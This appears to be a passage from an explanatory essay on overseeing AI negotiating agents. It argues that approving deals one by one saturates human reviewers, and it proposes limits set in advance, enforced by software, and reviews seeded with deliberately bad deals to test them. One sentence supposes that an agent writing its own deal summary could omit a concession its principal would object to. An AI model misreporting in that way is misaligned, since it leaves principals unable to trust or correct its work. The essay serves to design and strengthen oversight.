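Many systems let an agent negotiate freely and then ask a person to approve the result. The person has little real control if these requests come too quickly. A reviewer keeping up with the fastest pair of agents would have 1 minute 42 seconds per deal, enough to read about 425 of its 20,000 words. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems fail.

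Most reviewers would read a summary instead, but the agent that made the deal may also have written the summary, and could leave out the concession the principal would have objected to. Refusing the deal is also harder by then, because the other supplier has sold its stock, the counterpart expects a signature, and the reviewer would have to explain why the talks should start again.

People have more influence if they decide earlier and less often. Before negotiations begin, a principal can set a price limit and a list of forbidden terms and have ordinary software enforce them, so that the agent can't accept a deal that violates them, however persuasive the counterpart is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval only when an agent wants to make a high bid. A principal who reviewed five deals a day instead of 280 could spend an hour and a half on each, enough to read the whole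 record. To test whether the reviews work, the principal could mix a few deliberately bad deals in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops.
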